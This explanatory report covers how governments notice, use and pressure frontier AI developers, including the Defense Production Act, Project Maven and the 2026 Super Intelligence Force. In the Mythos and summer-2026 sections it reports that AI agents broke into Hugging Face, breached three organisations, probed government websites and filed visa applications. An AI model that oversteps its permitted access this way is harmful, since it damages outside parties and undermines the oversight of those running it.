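# How governments notice, seek and use frontier AI, and how they deal with the companies that build it

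## What roles can a government play in frontier AI, and why do private companies lead it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, program computers and answer scientific questions, whereas most older AI systems did a single job, such as recognising faces. A small number of companies, called developers, train frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Governments mostly do not train these models themselves, but they have strong reasons to care about them because many of the models' abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them.

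The terms "compute" and "model weights" also come up in almost every dispute between governments and developers. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and the final numbers are stored in a very large file. Whoever has that file and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers, including governments, depend on the developer to keep the service running.

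### The roles of a government

A government can stand in at least six relations to frontier AI and the companies that build it.

- It can be a customer, paying for access to models. US federal agencies used Anthropic's technology until February 2026, when President Trump directed them to stop after a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense, an episode that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) summarises.
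- It can be a tester. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examines frontier models by agreement with developers. When this happens before the public can use a model, it is pre-release testing.
- It can be a regulator. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, recounts.
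- It can be a funder. The United States put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.
- It can be an owner. The US Department of Energy's Summit and Sierra were among the largest AI supercomputers of 2019, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Ownership could also extend to model weights or to a whole company; the transfer of a company or industry to state ownership and control is nationalization.
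- It can be a user against rivals, when its armed forces or intelligence services turn AI on an adversary. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, applied image recognition to drone footage.

One state usually holds several of these roles at once, through different agencies. A defence ministry wants a model that does what its officers ask. A testing body wants early access and frank answers, which depend on developers' willingness where it works by agreement. A regulator may want to delay a release that the ministry funding the domestic industry wants to go ahead. These agencies answer to the same head of government but have different budgets and measures of success, so a government can take two positions on the same model at once. The roles also interfere with each other, because a developer that has just lost its defence contracts can still refuse to give CAISI's testers access.

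### Why the frontier is private

States paid for some of the most important technologies of the twentieth century. The US government funded and directed the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer, because it needed artillery firing tables. Neither technology had a commercial market at the time, so probably nobody else would have paid for them.

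The machines that train AI models followed the same pattern until a few years ago. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The record for the largest machine passed from governments to companies during that period.

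| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Power | Estimated hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 108,000 | not known | not known |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
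| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Companies' share of the total computing performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with owners in both sectors make up the rest. The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, against 1.9 for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference multiplies the ratio of company to public performance by about eight, which is enough to turn a clear public lead into a large private one. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

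The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The shift toward company ownership is much more certain, and it is probably larger than measured because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Ownership is also an imperfect guide to access, since a public body can rent compute from a cloud company.

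Pilz and colleagues give a commercial explanation. Summit and Sierra served many branches of science, and nobody expected them to earn money. In the early 2020s, companies began to train models that people would pay for, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Investors paid for more chips, companies used them to train better models, and those models attracted more users and investment. Companies also had a reason to build dozens of large systems, since they needed compute both to serve millions of users and to train the next model, while a government needed only a few for research.

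A shortage of public money does not explain the change very well. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, and the United States could have paid for something larger. CBS News, in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, reported that the administration was seeking a defence budget of $1.5 trillion. Colossus would take up about half of one per cent of that. Matching the whole industry would cost far more. Pilz and colleagues report that in 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon's cloud business announced plans to spend more than $100 billion. Those two plans alone come to about an eighth of the proposed defence budget. OpenAI planned to put up to $500 billion into its Stargate project over four years.

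Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025. Twelve years of federal AI contracts and grants equal about 7% of that one year's investment. European governments committed even less, about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom.

Stanford HAI puts Chinese private investment in AI in 2025 at $12.4 billion, less than a twenty-third of the American figure, but this leaves out state money. Stanford HAI also notes that China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies and sectors the authorities favour, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over those 24 years, this is under $8 billion a year, and adding it to the 2025 figure would cut the American lead from 23 times to about 14. The funds surely did not spend evenly, and the estimate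 stops before 2025, so the real ratio for private and state money combined is unknown.

Private leadership in frontier AI makes it harder for governments to follow the technology. When public laboratories and universities did the leading work, officials could find out about it fairly easily. Academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to about 10% in 2023, according to earlier research that Pilz and colleagues cite, and companies disclose less. A government may now struggle to find out how capable the newest models are, or even how much AI compute is on its own territory. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report on their largest systems.

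### Project Maven

A state that buys from private suppliers depends on their willingness to sell and, in AI, also on the people who work for them. The Pentagon learned this in 2018 through Project Maven, for which Google had an 18-month contract to provide technology that would help drone operators identify images on the battlefield. The software was far narrower than today's frontier models. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) recounts how the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the project that March. The first open clash between a defence customer and AI staff followed.

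Google said the work was for "non-offensive" purposes, but many employees thought software that sorts drone footage could plausibly help pick out people to kill. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by mid-April (Fortune, 2018), and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the number at about 4,000. The letter, quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook, asked Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work of this kind until it had them. About a dozen employees resigned in May, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter in their support.

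On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion. A week later Google published its principles, which ruled out work "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) criticised the pledge as vague.

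The employees' victory was limited. Google's work on Maven was to continue until the contract expired in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to forgo other military AI contracts. The Pentagon lost one supplier and continued the project. Still, a few thousand employees with no formal say over defence policy had changed what the US military could buy from one of the world's leading AI companies. They could do this because Google needed them, and probably also because it needed the Pentagon's money less.

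### The legal levers

Governments have their own ways to put pressure on AI companies. The US laws that matter most for frontier AI are the Defense Production Act, export controls and procurement rules.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The act originally had seven parts, or titles. Title II let the government requisition private property, but it lapsed in 1953, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explained in testimony to the House, so the act no longer offers a direct route to seizing a company's assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what the three surviving titles allow:

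- Title I lets the President require a company to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of its other orders. He must first find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.
- Title III lets him expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. President Trump invoked it in April 2026 for natural gas infrastructure.
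- Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, among them the power to set up voluntary agreements with industry and the power to gather information.

Biden's executive order on AI relied on the power to gather information in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. According to Lawfare, that precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. But it does not settle what the President could demand under Title I, which lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. An order to deliver an existing service sooner would raise different legal questions from an order to build a different model.

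Most of these powers are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that summer's stopgap funding bill, moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap into law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A separate House bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would renew the act until 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If it became law in that form, a President could no longer use Title I against a developer simply because he thought it necessary for defence. He would have to declare an emergency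 first.

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad, usually by requiring a government licence. The United States has applied them to AI chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. These controls can be very effective because American companies design the leading AI chips. Chinese developers have to use weaker American chips or domestic ones, which makes large systems more expensive to build.

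Procurement rules govern how agencies choose suppliers and what the contracts contain. They matter for AI because a developer normally has a usage policy that limits what customers may do with its models. A lawful-use clause overrides that policy and lets a government customer use the model for any purpose the law allows. A supply-chain-risk designation is a harsher measure. It is a finding that a supplier endangers the government's systems, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered one against Anthropic in February 2026. A developer can always turn down a contract, so the government's leverage through procurement depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing. A designation increases that loss because the government's other contractors may also have to stop working with the developer.

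## How do governments come to notice frontier AI?

Officials can pay a great deal of attention to AI, for instance by holding hearings and calling meetings, without understanding it well enough to judge claims about the technology, including a company's claims about the new model it is selling. Officials who can judge such claims may still lack the capacity to act, meaning the legal power, money and staff. A government can start paying attention within a week, but understanding and capacity usually take years to build.

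In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office got a new logo and web address, but its existing programmes and industry partnerships carried on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### Theories of government attention

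The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why some issues got officials' time and others did not. He described three streams that run mostly independently of one another:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to think the government should fix.
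- The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists often develop years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream holds elections, the public mood and changes of personnel.

Policy is most likely to change when all three come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. The people who bring them together, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, often already have a solution they favour.

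A focusing event can get a problem noticed. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. An oil spill is a good example. Frontier AI fits the definition less well because a developer's staff may know what a new model can do weeks or months before anyone in government does, so it matters a lot who tells officials.

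Kingdon's theory explains past decisions better than it predicts future ones, because analysts can nearly always find three streams after the fact. It does suggest that governments will respond to a surprise with proposals that were already circulating.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether states would notice a project that was close to building a machine far more intelligent than any human, and whether they would take it over. He thought a government would probably try to nationalize such a project on its own territory if it believed the project was close to success. Powerful states might also target foreign projects through espionage, theft or force. But states would have to detect these projects first, and Bostrom thought intelligence agencies might fail to do so, because the research might need little visible equipment and dangerous work could look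 much like ordinary computer science.

The part about equipment has not held up well. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres, and their owners boast about them. Outsiders still find it hard to know what the models can do, and officials have mostly learned about those capabilities from other people.

### From the National Security Commission to DeepSeek

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, through the annual defence act. Its main worry was China, which had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and no disaster had prompted the decision. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress was therefore learning about AI largely from the industry that would benefit from more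 government spending on it.

In its final report, of March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." It wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. Congress put some of the recommendations into defence acts, and in 2022 it set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, an idea that had many other supporters. Research funding fell far short of the proposal. Federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024 totalled less than the commission wanted for 2026 alone. In Kingdon's terms, the commission supplied the policy stream with proposals, and those that also promised factories in members' districts were probably easier to pass.

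OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was not much more capable than those OpenAI already sold to programmers, but now anyone could try it, including ministers and senators. Warnings from AI developers followed in the spring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

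The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the same three company heads that May and in June announced a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also turned a task force with £100 million of funding into the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and hired technical staff to test models. Of all the responses to ChatGPT, this one did the most to help a government understand the technology.

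President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. Reed's account shows that officials do not form their views of AI only from experts, though briefings surely counted for more than the film. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, when the politics had changed but the technology was no less capable.

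The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A month earlier, it had reported in a technical paper that the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, but few politicians had paid attention. On 27 January, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. That evening, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

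Share prices are a poor guide to what frontier AI costs to build. DeepSeek's $6 million figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, so it could not show that China had learned to build frontier models for almost nothing. Governments nonetheless acted quickly. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices. In April 2025 the United States tightened its chip controls by requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, then relaxed that policy in the summer. DeepSeek's release had drawn attention within a week, and about eight months later, on 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, published its own evaluation, which found DeepSeek's models behind leading American models.

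### Mythos and the summer of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. Later that month Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

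Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk about two months earlier, so one part of the government was taking advice from a company that another part was trying to shut out. Personal trust seems to have decided where information went. Amazon took its concerns about safety issues at Anthropic to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It did so around the time in June when the government restricted another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. One of Axios' sources said that people regarded Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. An informal route like this can be fast, but it depends on personal relationships and may leave out the officials who could test the claim.

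The incidents of the following summer involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that attackers had broken into its systems. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

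These cases suggest that the developer is not always the first to know. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible. A rule requiring developers to report what they know would have done little in those first days, so victims may also need somewhere to report.

Members of Congress from both parties reacted with alarm, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Trump's response was softer. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, and five days later he announced a task force.

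None of this looks like the takeover Bostrom described. Governments did not need spies to find the leading projects, and they mostly used smaller measures that were already available, such as meetings, chip licences and voluntary agreements. But this is weak evidence against his prediction, because he was writing about a project that a government believed was on the verge of superintelligence, and no government has said it believes that about any existing model.

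### Counting mentions

Stanford's AI Index counts mentions of AI in the proceedings of national legislatures. Its 2025 edition found 1,889 mentions across 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016. The growth since 2016 is too large to be an artifact of how the mentions are counted.

Smaller changes are less reliable. The previous edition of the index, which covered a different set of countries, gave 2,175 mentions for 2023. The gap between the two editions' figures for that year is larger than the growth from 2023 to 2024 reported in the newer edition.

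The count is also a poor measure of attention to frontier AI in particular, because it includes debates about subjects such as facial recognition in shops or chatbots in schools. It leaves out closed briefings and nearly everything that presidents and ministers do, which is where most of the American response in 2026 took place. It cannot show whether the speakers understood the subject. A search for "artificial intelligence" will also miss any politician who adopts Trump's new term, "super intelligence", instead.

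### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. He gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in a post that ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and Wiles.

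Clayton is an unusual choice. He is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and then served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He took office as intelligence chief only on 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that his new role puts him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His predecessor as AI adviser, or "czar", was the venture capitalist David Sacks.

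Trump's post did not explain the choice, but Clayton's remarks suggest a reason. In September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries would keep going, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). After his appointment he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries (quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). If the main danger comes from foreign rivals, it makes sense to put the intelligence chief in charge. His personal standing may matter too, since *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found mostly positive opinions of him in Washington.

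On 13 October prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. Clayton said the case showed how far people would go to catch up with the United States (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Espionage is a familiar subject for an intelligence chief, but the summer's break-ins were different. American companies' own systems caused them during tests, so stronger defences against foreign spies would not have stopped them.

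The task force's charter calls for measures to improve the readiness of government and industry, and for a report on risks that include cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties and the effects of too much regulation, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju*, which relays an account by Politico. The charter specifically mentions biosecurity and the water supply. The task force must also review how the government hears about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing authorities, The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* reports. Whether the law should require developers to report such incidents is an open question, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

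The leaders adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that they asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, the previous AI czar, co-chairs that council, so he will help write the assessment that his successor relies on.

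Michael is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. This threat is rather weak, since it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late without breaking an existing law.

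The task force has 120 days to report, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027 if counted from the adoption of the charter. No finished report was public in early December 2026. Frances Townsend, a homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, was still arguing then about what the task force should do, in a commentary listed as RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). Wiles can extend the task force's life or move its functions to another agency.

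So far the Super Intelligence Force has brought more attention and some coordination. All four leaders have other demanding jobs, and the charter relies on powers their agencies already had. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. That seems fair, since a future president could abolish it as easily as Trump created it. A working system for reporting incidents would be more valuable than the report, because officials would no longer have to wait for a company to publish a blog post or call a cabinet secretary it trusts.

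The Justice Department also set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two deputies of Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It targets misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

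According to the National Law Review, the body coordinates the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keeps offices from getting in each other's way, recommends enforcement priorities, deals with Clayton's group, takes over the work of an earlier AI task force, writes guidance on prosecutions and advises on legislation. It asks prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. This is not formally a power of approval, but the National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to make their case. That could help a developer under investigation, even though the body is meant to strengthen enforcement.

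### Do developers' warnings draw the state in?

Developers have said alarming things about their own products for years, and a common view is that this persuaded governments to take an interest. The timing often fits that view. Sunak met the company heads shortly before he announced his summit, and Anthropic announced Mythos before the meetings of April 2026. The Super Intelligence Force followed several disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI.

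Some cases do not fit this pattern. DeepSeek got Washington's attention by performing well, without a warning from anyone. Trump had largely dismissed the industry's fears by the time he created the task force, and four industry representatives told Politico that he had not broadly informed the industry beforehand. Clayton talks mostly about staying ahead of rivals. Developers' warnings appear to work best when they come with something officials can observe, such as a product held back from sale or a break-in at a named company. The warnings have much less influence over what officials then decide to worry about.

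Comparisons with nuclear weapons are the most contentious of these warnings. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison supports the case for export controls, but it also makes a company's ownership of its AI harder to justify. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb.

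Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an informal adviser to Trump, rejects the analogy with nuclear weapons. He argues that huge numbers of people use Nvidia's processors for ordinary purposes such as games and medical imaging, and that he would happily recommend them to his own family, which nobody would do with an atomic bomb. He has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, but his point is a good one. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, a chip or a general-purpose model has thousands, nearly all of them harmless, and controls tight enough for plutonium would block most of them.

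His argument is stronger for chips than for particular models. Most uses of a processor are innocent, but that is little evidence about the risks of a model that can break into banks, and wide distribution makes a dangerous ability harder to control. Governments have also restricted technologies that nobody thought of as bombs. The United States kept most encryption software on its munitions list until 1996, even though banks needed it. So rejecting the nuclear analogy would not end state interest in AI. Clayton has pointed to a different approach, the risk management that the SEC and the Federal Reserve expect of financial firms. The companies stay in private hands and a supervisor checks their controls, which requires a supervisor who understands them.

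## What do governments want from frontier AI that developers do not?

A developer mainly has to satisfy its customers and investors. A government also has to think about people who never bought the model, such as hospital patients who are harmed when an attacker uses it to shut down the hospital's computers. Economists call benefits or harms to people outside a transaction externalities. These account for much of the difference between what governments and developers want.

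### Why states treat a technology as strategic

Politicians often call a technology "strategic" without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a way to decide which technologies need attention from the top of government. They multiply three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

- Importance is the economic or military usefulness of the asset.
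- Externality is the extent to which companies, or individual branches of the armed forces, will handle the asset badly for the country as a whole because they do not receive all the benefits or bear all the costs.
- Nationalization is the extent to which these outside effects favour one nation over its rivals. The word has nothing to do with state ownership here, and "rivalry" would be a clearer name.

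An asset needs a reasonable score on all three because the scores are multiplied, so a single score near zero brings the total near zero. Infantry platoons depend on machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the guns do not need a president's attention. Basic science papers are important, and companies underfund the research behind them, but rival countries can read them too.

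Ding and Dafoe describe three main kinds of externality. Some assets, such as aircraft engines, are cumulative, so early leaders build up an advantage that newcomers struggle to match. Others, such as railways, work like infrastructure and benefit many industries that did not pay for them. A third kind creates dependency, because a few suppliers could cut a country off. During the First World War, for example, a British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

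Chips involve all three kinds. Only a few companies can afford to develop them, better chips improve technologies as different as robots and radar, and a handful of factories supply the world. Ding and Dafoe give chips a 1 on every factor in a simplified version of the formula that allows only scores of 0 and 1.

They did not score a consumer chatbot, but it would probably score much lower. Chatbots have some importance because many people find them useful. However, the developer collects a good part of the value through subscriptions, and users can switch to a competitor if one service closes. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot gets 0.5 for importance and 0.2 for each of the other two factors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these gives a strategic level of 0.02. Advanced chips with 0.9 on every factor would get 0.73, about 36 times as much. Doubling the chatbot's importance would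 raise its strategic level to only 0.04.

A government may care little about a chatbot with millions of users but a great deal about an ability of the underlying model that most of those users never asked for. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws is an example. Most of the harm from an attack with such a model would fall on people who have no contract with Anthropic, and the attacker could be a hostile state.

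The formula's main weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure its factors, so a ministry that wants money can give its favourite industry high scores. A historical case in Ding and Dafoe's paper shows how badly governments can judge which industries are strategic. In 1986 the United States treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries, although many of the machines were standard models that no single country dominated. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that could have made the United States less dependent on Japan.

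Ding and Dafoe thought AI's infrastructure effects mattered most, because AI could raise productivity across the economy over several decades. They complained that policymakers focused too much on dependency, especially for chips. They wrote before ChatGPT, and a model that can break into computer systems strengthens the case for treating AI as a security problem. Still, their argument suggests that a government could win the contest over chips and gain little if its own hospitals, factories and ministries are slow to use AI.

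### Comparing priorities

According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in *The Cairo Review*, a journal of international affairs, the US government wants the best models available inside its own secure systems, on conditions it can shape. Developers are happy to sell to it but have other priorities.

| Priority | What a government wants | What a developer wants | Document or act |
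|---|---|---|---|
| Assured access | A model that works whenever officials need it | Freedom to leave a contract | Google declined in 2018 to renew its Project Maven contract |
| Secrecy | Classified tests and uses | Trade secrets, but publicity for new abilities | A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary classified testing; Anthropic announced Mythos publicly |
| Protection of model weights | To keep them from hostile states | To keep them from competitors, unless it publishes them | Biden's order of 2023 required reports on weights; DeepSeek publishes its weights |
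| Advantage over rivals | A lead over other countries | A lead over other companies, including domestic ones | Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown; Amodei asked developers to stop competing for supremacy |
| Control over use | Any lawful use | Limits set by its usage policy | Hegseth ordered a supply-chain-risk designation against Anthropic |
| Speed | To stay ahead of foreign rivals | To reach the market first, though some now want to slow down | Trump and Amodei clashed over pace in September 2026 |
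| Revenue | Little, compared with security | Enough to pay for compute | The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 although Anthropic judged it ready for release |
| Reputation | Voters' confidence | The trust of customers and recruits | Trump assured the public that robots would not take over; Google published AI principles after the Maven protest |
| Staff consent | Officials and soldiers who follow orders | Engineers who do not resign | Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Maven |

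Assured access matters most when only one supplier can do the job. In November 1988 the American company Avtex announced it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, and the available supply would have run out before a replacement could be certified. Officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open, as Ding and Dafoe recount. The Pentagon could become similarly dependent on a developer whose model runs in its classified systems. A developer can also object to particular uses of its product, which Avtex had no reason to do.

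Governments and developers both want to protect model weights, but governments probably want more protection. If foreign spies steal a developer's weights, the developer loses some business, and its country may lose a military advantage. Because the developer does not bear that second loss, it will tend to spend less on security than the government would like, unless a law or contract requires more.

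### Where interests coincide, and where developers differ

The Cairo Review lists what developers need from governments, including chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. Trump has mostly sided with developers on these needs. He complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. Opposition to new data centres had by then become a campaign issue for candidates in both parties.

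Export controls divide the industry. In a long essay in January 2026, Amodei supported controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls cost it little and hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia loses sales.

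The controls may also harm the state that imposes them. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking machines. American companies had about half of the world market, so the United States could put pressure on China by refusing to sell it the machines. But European and Japanese companies could then take over the Chinese orders, leaving the American companies with less money to keep their lead.

Developers also disagree about how to deal with China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, possibly including China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The Cairo Review prefers this approach to Anthropic's, which in its view mixes arguments for safety and for American dominance. The more dangerous Anthropic says its models are, the more reason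 China has to see American developers as part of a national security project. The criticism is fair, but China's government had its own reasons for competing. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came years before Anthropic existed.

### Lessons from aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography

The US government has had similar disagreements with other industries. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) compared aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, treating each as a contest among three groups with lasting goals. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research.

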